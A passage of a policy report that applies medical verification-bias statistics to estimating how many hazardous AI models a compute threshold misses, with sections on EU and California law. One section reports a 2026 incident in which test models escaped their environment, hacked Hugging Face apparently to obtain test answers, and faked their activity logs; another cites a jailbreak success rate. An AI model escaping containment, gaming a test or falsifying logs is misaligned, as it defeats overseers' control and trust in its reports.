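With 100 flagged models, 30% of them hazardous, and 900 unflagged models, 2 in 90 of them hazardous, the corrected sensitivity is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%. The regulator needs to know *N*₀, the number of unflagged models, as well as the evaluation results. If *N*₀ were 1,800, the same rate of 2 in 90 would imply 40 misses and a sensitivity of 43%.

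The correction can be large. Miller and colleagues studied a heart scan in 14,273 patients, using an X-ray of the heart's arteries as the reference standard. According to Cronin and Vickers, only 97 of the 6,745 patients with normal scans had the X-ray. Among the patients who had it, the scan's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 13%. Pavlou and colleagues report that the Begg–Greenes correction changed these figures to 65% and 67%.

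The method works only if selection for the reference evaluation depends solely on the screen result and other features that the evaluators have recorded, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". Among models with the same screen result and recorded features, a hazardous model must be as likely to be evaluated as a harmless one. De Groot and colleagues note that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, because the test would require the information they did not collect. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests*, relay a recommendation to give the reference standard to a random share of the people who screen negative. Random selection ensures that the assumption holds.

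Day and colleagues had no such sample in their own study, in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer and were offered a biopsy if any test was positive. Only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. Correcting for verification bias raised the estimated specificity of every test but left the sensitivities much the same. The unchanged sensitivities are weak evidence that the tests miss few cancers, because the researchers could count cancers that one test missed and another caught but had almost no way to find those that all three missed. A regulator that used several screens, such as compute, revenue and a cheap benchmark, would have the same difficulty with models that none of them flagged.

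The corrected sensitivity is also unstable when evaluators find very few misses. In the 1,000-model example, finding one hazardous model in the sample instead of two would raise the estimate from 60% to 75%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A study of 435 women reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, but it had found no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. The heart-scan study had 32 false negatives, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its corrected sensitivity by only about three percentage points.

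### When evaluators choose the most suspicious models

Evaluators with a limited budget would probably pick the unflagged models that worried them rather than a random sample. Suppose that 20 of the 900 unflagged models are hazardous, and that the regulator's staff evaluate 90 that worry them and find 12 of the 20.

Among the evaluated models, the sensitivity is now 30 of 42, or 71%, which overstates the true 60%. The negative predictive value is 78 of 90, or 87%, which understates the true 98%. Scaling up the results makes the sensitivity estimate much worse, because it treats the 90 suspicious models as typical of all models below the threshold. The 12 misses become 120, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 20%.

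Studies of thyroid nodules have a similar problem. These lumps in the neck are sometimes cancerous, and a needle biopsy often cannot determine whether they are. Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, reviewed 49 studies of tests for such nodules. Verification bias was the most common flaw, because generally only patients who had surgery had their tissue definitively examined. Doctors presumably did not operate on nodules that seemed benign, whatever the test under study showed.

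Cortes and colleagues expect this selection to raise the positive predictive value, lower the negative predictive value and perhaps inflate sensitivity. The published negative predictive values may therefore be too low for molecular tests, which doctors use mainly to rule out cancer. Cortes and colleagues infer these effects from how the studies selected patients and do not measure their size, but their reasoning is still a useful warning against assuming that verification bias always makes a test look better. Predictive values are free of this bias only when selection within the flagged and unflagged groups is unrelated to whether a case has the condition.

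Evaluators can partly correct for verification bias by recording why they chose each model. Suppose that 100 of the 900 unflagged models were trained on biological data, and that the regulator evaluates 50 of these and 40 of the other 800. It finds 9 hazardous models in the biological group and none in the other group. Treating all 90 evaluations as one sample implies 90 misses and a sensitivity of 25%. Scaling up each group separately implies 18 misses among the biological models and none among the rest, for a sensitivity of 63%. The second estimate is better, although finding no hazardous models among 40 is weak evidence that there are none among 800.

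When many features are recorded, the groups soon become too small for this approach. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing verdict with several plausible values based on similar cases. The spread of the results reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing verdicts. No version of the method can correct for unrecorded hunches that influenced which cases were verified.

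### When unflagged models get a different evaluation

A regulator might try to avoid missing data by giving every unflagged model a less intensive check. This replaces partial verification with differential verification, which is harder to notice because the table has no missing entries.

Suppose the 100 flagged models get the full reference evaluation, while the 900 unflagged ones get a short multiple-choice test that detects only 5 of the 20 hazardous models among them. The threshold then appears to catch 30 of 35 hazardous models, a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 60%. The apparent specificity is 93%, almost exactly right. The Begg–Greenes method, which estimates missing verdicts, can't correct the sensitivity because every model already has a verdict.

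De Groot and colleagues reanalysed an emergency medicine study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it had an X-ray. The others were supposed to get a telephone call seven to ten days later, and to return for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. Contrary to the plan, 181 of them had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone, assuming that the 181 were typical. Their estimate of the negative predictive value was lower than the published figure and below the 97% that the original researchers had wanted.

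Sometimes the two checks disagree because they measure different things. A pathologist can find inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed without surgery, while a doctor who waited would have recorded no appendicitis. Similarly, an AI model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm. If a regulator tests flagged models for capability but counts an unflagged model as hazardous only after a serious incident, it will count dangerous unflagged models that nobody has misused as harmless and overestimate the threshold's sensitivity. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test.

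Differential verification can also make a screen look less accurate than it is. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, this happens when a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up. A regulator might test flagged models only at release but keep monitoring unflagged ones. If an unflagged model was harmless at release and acquired a dangerous capability through fine-tuning six months later, the regulator would count it as a miss. A flagged model that changed in the same way would still count as a false alarm.

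### Correcting the PSA test for selective biopsy

The best-known attempts to measure verification bias concern prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood to screen for prostate cancer. In the early 2000s, doctors usually recommended a biopsy when a man's PSA was above about 4 nanograms per millilitre. Men below that level seldom had one, so nobody knew how many cancers the test was missing.

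Punglia and colleagues (2003) tried to work this out with statistics. According to Karr's *Lowdown on PSA levels* (2003), they used the records of 6,691 men in a screening study at Washington University in St. Louis between 1995 and 2001. Only 705 of the men (11%) had had a biopsy, which was done if their PSA was above 2.6 or a rectal examination seemed suspicious. The researchers used these men's data to model how the chance of cancer depended on PSA and other recorded features such as age, race, family history and rectal examination result. They then applied the model to the men without biopsies to estimate what would have happened if every man had had a biopsy.

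Bradley and colleagues give the results for men under 60 at a cut-off of 4.1. The last row of the table shows the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it.

| Measure | Biopsied men only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43% | 18% |
| Specificity | 78% | 98% |
| Area under the curve | 0.69 | 0.86 |

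The correction made the usual cut-off look much worse at finding cancer. It now appeared to miss 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in men of 60 and over. But PSA looked better at distinguishing men with cancer from men without it. Punglia and colleagues concluded that the cut-off was too high and suggested considering 2.6, particularly for younger men.

Their estimates depend on the missing-at-random assumption, and they acknowledged that unrecorded variables might have affected both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Cronin and Vickers worked out from the published tables that no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. The correction therefore implied that none of the roughly 2,300 such men had cancer. If a biopsy had found just one case among them, the area under the curve would have dropped from 0.86 to about 0.78.

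Cronin and Vickers argue that researchers should not calculate corrected figures for PSA levels at which no man has a biopsy. The equivalent mistake for a compute threshold would be to evaluate unflagged models just below 10^25 FLOP and assume the pattern continues down to 10^23 FLOP.

### Biopsies below the usual cut-off

Thompson and colleagues (2004) had biopsies from men whom doctors had no reason to suspect of having cancer, which Punglia and colleagues lacked. The men were in the placebo group of a large trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer. When they joined, they were at least 55 and had a normal rectal examination and a PSA of 3 or less. They had both tests every year for seven years, and the researchers then asked all those without a cancer diagnosis to have a biopsy, whatever their test results. The 2004 paper covers the 2,950 men who had this biopsy and whose examinations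 had always been normal, with a PSA that never went above 4.

The biopsies found cancer in 449 of the men, or 15%. The rate rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% in men with a level of 0.5 or less to 26.9% in men with levels between 3.1 and 4.0, so no level ruled out cancer.

Routine practice could not have shown this, because doctors had no reason to biopsy these men. Their cancers would have gone into medical records as true negatives or not at all. Leslie Ford, who took part in the research, said in the National Cancer Institute's *Some Men with Low PSAs Have Prostate Cancer* (2004) that most of them would not have been diagnosed outside the study. Cronin and Vickers used the trial's data to estimate that there might be well over 100 cancers among the men with a PSA below 0.9 in Punglia and colleagues' study, where the earlier correction had implied none.

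The 15% figure describes only men below the cut-off, and calculating the test's sensitivity also requires data on men above it. A follow-up by Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, included 5,587 men from the placebo group who had had at least one biopsy, 1,225 of whom had cancer. A cut-off of 4.1 had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. Lowering it to 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4% but reduced specificity to 38.9%.

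The sensitivity of 20.5% is close to the 18% that Punglia and colleagues had estimated for younger men, which is some evidence that their correction worked at the usual cut-off. But the area under the curve was only 0.678, well below their 0.86. The two groups of men are not strictly comparable, because the trial had excluded men who already had a PSA above 3. Some of those men must have had cancers that the test would have caught, so excluding them probably lowered the measured sensitivity. This is a spectrum effect in addition to the verification problem.

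Only 67 of the 449 missed cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to grow and spread. Thompson warned that a lower cut-off would lead to more treatment of tumours that would never have caused harm. PSA was also better at picking out the highest-grade cancers, with an area under the curve of 0.827, compared with 0.678 for any cancer. A regulator that began evaluating unflagged models might likewise find that most of the hazardous ones only just met the definition of hazardous. In that case, the threshold's sensitivity would still be low, but that would be a weak argument for lowering the threshold.

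## Which AI models are evaluated in practice

Thompson and colleagues could measure what the PSA test missed because they offered biopsies to men with normal results. No regulator appears to have done the equivalent for AI by evaluating a random sample of models below a compute threshold. Legal duties to evaluate models follow the threshold closely. Governments and developers also test models below it for their own reasons, so actual evaluations follow it less closely.

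### Duties that start at the threshold

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Providers of other general-purpose models must document their evaluation results but can decide how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. The Act generally exempts open-source models below the threshold even from this documentation duty.

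The one official route to evaluating an unflagged model is through the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can alert the Commission to any general-purpose model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. This could catch a dangerous model that the threshold missed, but evaluating models because they are suspected of being dangerous reveals little about unflagged models in general.

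California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers' duties more finely. Every developer of a flagged model must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases the model, publish basic facts such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. Only developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also follow a published safety framework and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, but the law lets the company choose the method.

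Normally every three months, these large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers can't use them to check how well the threshold works.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours under its amended law, which takes effect in January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws otherwise use much the same tools as California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026): transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three states apply these duties to models above 10^26 operations.

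### Unflagged models that evaluators have tested

Several well-known evaluations cover models below both the European and Californian thresholds. The compute figures in the table are estimates based on the developers' published details. DeepSeek's and Kimi's models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula for dense models applies only to the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the DeepSeek models in the table, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

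| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the European threshold | Why evaluators chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% | Prominent Chinese models with fast-growing use |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | Leading Chinese model at its release |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | Its developer was about to release the weights |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2% | Researchers trained them for the experiment |

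The DeepSeek and Kimi figures cover only the pretraining of the base models. Later training adds to them, but both would stay below 10^25 FLOP even if doubled.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

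DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, one version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters for safety, but it doesn't settle whether the model should be classified as hazardous. A model that agrees to assist with an attack may still be too weak to give expert-level help, and CAISI compared models with one another instead of testing them against a fixed level of danger.

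CAISI reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable from China when it was released, but less capable than the leading American models.

OpenAI came closer to testing for a fixed dangerous capability before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might, and then tested it.

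The resulting versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss slightly increased the biology capabilities available but did not substantially advance the frontier. The study is fairly good evidence that this unflagged model was a true negative by OpenAI's standard, because Wallace and colleagues worked hard to draw out its abilities. A limitation is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and wanted to release the model.

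OpenAI reported that the training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even at full speed it would be about 7.5 × 10^24. The model was therefore probably below the compute thresholds in both jurisdictions, and neither threshold would have required the study.

The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on much smaller open models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the institute, the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this well, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.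 The filtered and unfiltered models took about the same compute to train, so a compute threshold could not distinguish between them, however much their biological knowledge differed.

### Why these models are not a random sample

It made sense for the evaluators to prioritize widely used models over obscure ones and to check irreversible releases carefully. But because they chose models for these reasons, their results are a poor guide to the unflagged population as a whole.

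Choosing models for their prominence can distort a sensitivity estimate in either direction, as choosing them on suspicion did in the earlier example of 90 worrying models. Counting only the misses that evaluators happen to find overstates the threshold's sensitivity, while treating the chosen models as typical can greatly understate it.

The DeepSeek, Kimi and gpt-oss models were all among the most capable open-weight models, and hazardous models are probably more common in that group than among all unflagged general-purpose models. Extrapolating from them to all unflagged models would therefore overestimate how many hazardous models the screen misses.

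Leaving out specialised models biases the estimate in the opposite direction. None of the three is a biological design tool, and finding no dangerous capability in a chatbot is no evidence about such tools, which may need far less compute to become dangerous. The biological tools index fills part of this gap, but its team also picked tools because they were advanced. An analyst who relied only on well-known language models could therefore find no misses and wrongly conclude that none existed.

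The three models' training compute is also only about a third of the European threshold. Their results provide little evidence about models trained with a hundredth as much compute, where the screen's failures would be more surprising and perhaps harder to notice.

### Incidents as a second way to find misses

Breast-screening programmes use both biopsies and counts of interval cancers to learn what mammograms missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Cancer registries record tumours whatever the mammogram showed, so a programme can match its own records against a registry's to find missed cancers that nobody was looking for. The count is an imperfect measure of misses because some tumours begin after the screen and some slow-growing ones stay hidden for years.

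The counterpart for AI is an incident in which an unflagged model turns out to have a dangerous capability. An incident counts as a miss only if someone identifies the model and establishes that it was below the threshold, which is often difficult. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. Without knowing which products they used and whether these gave any real help, an analyst cannot place any of these cases in the two-by-two table.

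An absence of incidents is even weaker evidence. A determined attacker may never have tried to misuse a hazardous model, and if someone misused an open model on private hardware, the model's developer would not be able to observe the misuse.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

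Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 AI agents, each a separate running instance working on a task, joined the attack. They count as at most a handful of cases for judging a compute threshold, because the threshold classifies models and all of these agents ran on very few models.

OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. Their inquiry covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

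So the public learned about these events from the companies and the press. California's reporting law produced none of the disclosures.

### Why California's law did not apply

Officials, journalists and OpenAI have given or implied different reasons for this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. "Threshold" could mean the compute cutoff or the seriousness of the incident. A spokesperson for the office suggested it meant seriousness, saying that the law is not intended to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

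The wording of the law supports this reading. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

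The published accounts of the Hugging Face incident describe a serious break-in, but no deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, so deception is the only ground under the law that could apply. Deception is arguable because METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but it is doubtful that this exclusion applies, because OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills and had not set out to make them deceive anyone. Officials may also have judged that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

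OpenAI's response implies another explanation, that the models had not been released. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But the existing law covers some unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and the state's incident reports must indicate whether an incident involved internal use. The duty to publish risk assessments, however, applies only when a developer makes a model available to others.

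The compute threshold might also have been an obstacle. Nobody seems to have published the training compute of the models involved, and McCandlish's disclosure makes it plausible that a very capable model could fall below 10^26 FLOP. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local interprets "thresholds" as levels of threat, but the word could also refer to the compute threshold.

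California's later documents, together with the statute and the emergency office's statement, make the narrow definition of an incident the most likely reason this one was kept out. The governor's September order asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, and the recent hacks were the obvious examples, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The recommendations of 18 November would expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These changes would address all the suggested obstacles, so the recommendations alone can't prove which one kept the incident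 out.

If this is right, the incident is not evidence that the compute threshold missed a hazardous model. OpenAI's models may well have been above 10^26 FLOP, and so correctly flagged, while the reporting rule failed to capture what they did.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under European law, although similar ones in future may not be. Andrš adds that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Regulators applying different laws could therefore count different numbers of incidents for the same models.

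### Reporting duties repeat the verification problem

A cancer registry is useful for checking mammograms because doctors report tumours whatever the screening result. But SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents only for flagged models.

The effect is the same as evaluating mostly flagged models. In the 1,000-model example, 30 hazardous models were flagged and 20 were not. If one in five of each group causes a serious incident within a year, there are 6 incidents above the threshold and 4 below it. The regulator learns of all 6 incidents above the threshold through the law, but of only one below it, through press reports. An analyst working from these 7 known incidents would estimate the threshold's sensitivity at 86%, but it is 60%.

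If every developer reported incidents, this bias would disappear, but the incidents might still be unrepresentative. If flagged models have many more users, they may cause incidents at twice the rate of unflagged ones. The regulator would then learn of 12 incidents above the threshold and 4 below it, so the apparent sensitivity would be 75%. Weak safeguards on unflagged open models would instead lower the apparent sensitivity.

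To be useful for judging a threshold, incident reports would also need to include which version of a model was involved and how much compute had gone into it. SB 53 asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence they must keep.

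This matters because California plans to revise its threshold in light of experience. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must assess recent evidence and consider thresholds used elsewhere, the views of interested parties, and how early, simply and verifiably a developer can tell whether it is covered. But the law doesn't specifically require the department to estimate how many hazardous models the current threshold misses, and the state's reporting system will provide little evidence on this.

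*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes producing evidence for future policy as a central purpose of SB 53. It also says that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law can serve its purpose quite well for flagged models, because a regulator may learn that some of their capabilities are more or less dangerous than expected. But the state also needs evidence about models below the threshold to choose where to put it.

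The November recommendations might provide some of the missing evaluations. If independent testing became compulsory for all AI companies, the state would get evaluations of models both above and below the compute threshold. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", so a future law could easily keep a threshold and leave the same gap.

### Evaluations that developers choose to run

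The strongest evidence against a severe verification problem is that the largest developers already test many models without regard to the legal thresholds. The gpt-oss study is one example. Anthropic's testing is another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls the company's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming solid, with strong efforts to elicit the models' capabilities. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish said, some of the most thoroughly tested models in the world are probably unflagged in California.

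Developers also evaluate models before release. A month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had become capable enough that it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Companies do this kind of testing because of their own concerns about capability, so it could well continue if the legal threshold moved.

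The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that some of this work was a response to the law. Some of the frameworks lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Two California laws signed in 2026 set standards for outside evaluators, but neither requires a company to hire one.

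Cost also limits which models are evaluated. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A small company or university laboratory with a biological model is unlikely to spend money on this scale unless required to. Whether a model is voluntarily evaluated therefore depends more on the size of its developer than on the size of the model.

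Suppose, in the 1,000-model example, that 200 models come from large developers that evaluate everything they make, and that the other developers test very little:

| Developers | Hazardous and flagged | Hazardous and unflagged | Non-hazardous and flagged | Non-hazardous and unflagged | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 200 models | 20 | 5 | 40 | 135 | 80% |
| Others, 800 models | 10 | 15 | 30 | 745 | 40% |
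| All 1,000 models | 30 | 20 | 70 | 880 | 60% |

If the large developers published every result, an analyst could calculate the 80% in the first row without verification bias, because those developers' decision to evaluate a model did not depend on its compute. But most of the missed models come from the other developers, so quoting 80% for all 1,000 models would replace verification bias with spectrum bias.

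## Estimating accuracy when unflagged models are rarely checked

A regulator can avoid both biases by evaluating a random sample of unflagged models, much as Day and colleagues recommend for patients who screen negative. The main difficulty is sample size. Hazardous models are probably rare below the threshold, so a small sample may contain none of them even if the threshold misses many.

### How much a random sample can show

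In the 1,000-model example, the threshold flags 100 models, 30 of them hazardous, and leaves 900 unflagged. Suppose the regulator evaluates a random 90 of the 900 and finds no hazardous models. Its best estimate of the threshold's sensitivity is 100%, but the sample could have missed some hazardous models by chance.

If the regulator checks *n* of *N* unflagged models, each hazardous model has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of falling outside the sample. If there are *H* hazardous models, the chance that all of them fall outside it is roughly:

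chance of finding none ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*H*

In a random sample of 90 of the 900 unflagged models, each hazardous model has a 90% chance of being left out. If there are *H* hazardous models, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.9^*H*, which falls to 5% at *H* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28. So if the 90 evaluations find no hazardous models, the threshold could still have missed about 28 at 95% confidence, and its sensitivity could be as low as 30 / (30 + 28), or 52%.

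Showing a sensitivity of 90% takes far more work. Since 30 / (30 + *H*) is at least 90% only if *H* is 3 or less, the regulator has to rule out 4 or more misses. That requires (1 − *n*/900)^4 to be no more than 5%, so *n* must be about 474, or just over half of the unflagged models. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Sensitivity to be shown | Most misses allowed | Checks needed, if none finds a hazardous model |
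|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 30 | 82 |
| At least 75% | 10 | 214 |
| At least 90% | 3 | 474 |
| At least 95% | 1 | 699 |

These are the most favourable cases. If the sample contained one hazardous model, the regulator would need about 676 checks instead of 474 to show 90% sensitivity. In the earlier version of the example, the regulator found 2 hazardous models among 90 and estimated the sensitivity at 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from 3 to 67, so the sensitivity could be between 31% and 91%.

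Medical screening studies have the same problem. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which about 10% had the reference test, mostly those with high screening results. The corrected estimate of the screening test's overall accuracy was about as precise as an estimate from 100 patients who all had the reference test.

Mistakes in the reference evaluation widen the range further. If the evaluators recognise only half of the hazardous models they check, each hazardous model below the threshold has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. Finding no misses in a sample of 90 is then compatible with up to about 58 hazardous models below the threshold, and the sensitivity could be as low as 34%.

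### Sampling some classes more heavily

With a simple random sample, most evaluations go to models that nobody expects to be hazardous. A regulator can do better with stratified sampling, which means dividing the unflagged models into groups by class and training compute, then sampling the more worrying groups more heavily. The regulator still chooses models at random within each group.

The analyst then has to undo the uneven sampling. Inverse-probability weighting, one of the methods that Alonzo (2014) reviews in *Verification Bias*, counts each evaluated model as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A model with a 20% chance of selection, for example, stands for five models. The estimate is:

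estimated sensitivity = total weight of flagged hazardous models / total weight of all hazardous models found

Suppose the regulator divides its 90 evaluations like this:

| Unflagged models | Number | Evaluated | Weight | Hazardous models found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, within a factor of ten of the threshold | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| General-purpose, smaller | 600 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
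| Biological | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Other specialised | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 900 | 90 | | 6 | 20 |

The regulator evaluates every flagged model, so each has a weight of 1. The estimated sensitivity is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%. Without the weights, 6 hazardous models in 90 would give an estimate of 60 misses and a sensitivity of 33%.

Because the weights are large, one hazardous model among the 25 smaller general-purpose models sampled would add 24 misses and lower the estimated sensitivity to 41%. Finding none is also weak evidence that such models are harmless, because at 95% confidence there could still be about 66 hazardous models among those 600. A regulator might have other reasons to think they are harmless, such as the upper limits on capability that Zhang and colleagues estimated at each level of compute, but it should state that argument openly because the sample alone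 does not support the conclusion.

Weighting cannot correct for a class that the regulator never samples, because the class's selection probability is zero and its weight, 1 divided by that probability, is undefined. If the regulator had skipped the 100 other specialised models, it would still have calculated a sensitivity of 60%, but only by treating all of them as harmless. If all 100 were hazardous, the true sensitivity would be 20%. The regulator should either evaluate a few models from every class or state which classes its estimate excludes.

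Stratified sampling also deals with spectrum bias, because it gives a separate estimate for each class. Suppose that 28 of the 30 flagged hazardous models are general-purpose and 2 are biological. The threshold's estimated sensitivity is then 28 of 38, or 74%, for general-purpose models and 2 of 12, or 17%, for biological ones. If the number of hazardous biological models later tripled to 36 and the sensitivity within each class stayed the same, the threshold would flag 34 of 74 hazardous models, or 46%, down from the original 60%. The regulator could calculate the new figure from an updated count of hazardous models in each class.

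Medical records rarely show how likely each patient was to get the reference test, so researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities. Errors in the probabilities bias the weighted estimate. Alonzo describes "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of who gets the test with a model of who has the disease and need only one of them to be right. A regulator that draws its own sample knows the probabilities and can avoid this problem, as long as developers cooperate. If developers with something to hide are more likely to refuse, the weights will again be wrong.

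### Bounds when selection was not random

If evaluators did not record why they chose the models they checked, nobody can calculate the weights. For data like these, *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) calculates every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the missing results could produce, and calls this set the "test ignorance region".

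In the earlier example, the regulator's staff picked the 90 unflagged models that worried them most and found 12 hazardous ones. Any number of the other 810 could be hazardous. If none is, the sensitivity is 30 of 42, or 71%, and the specificity is 93%. If all 810 are, the sensitivity is 3.5% and the specificity is 53%.

This range is too wide to be much use for policy, but it can show that a claim is impossible. Using only the evaluated models, an analyst would report a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 53%. Either figure could be correct, but not both, because the sensitivity figure requires all 810 unchecked models to be harmless and the specificity figure requires all of them to be hazardous.

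Alonzo gives an example of such an impossible pair. Doctors gave 487 emergency patients with chest pain an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress, but only 78 went on to have the X-ray that shows whether their arteries are diseased. Among those 78, the scan had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. It could not have had both values across all 487 patients, whatever X-rays of the other 409 would have shown. The Begg–Greenes correction gave a possible pair, with a sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 94%.

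To narrow the bounds, an analyst has to assume something about how the evaluators chose. One approach, which Alonzo credits to Zhou, uses the ratio between a hazardous model's chance of selection and a harmless model's. For the 90 worrying models, the ratio has this effect:

| How likely staff were to pick a hazardous model, relative to a harmless one | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
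| Equally likely | 120 | 20% |
| 3 times as likely | 44 | 41% |
| 5 times as likely | 27 | 53% |
| 10 times as likely | 14 | 69% |

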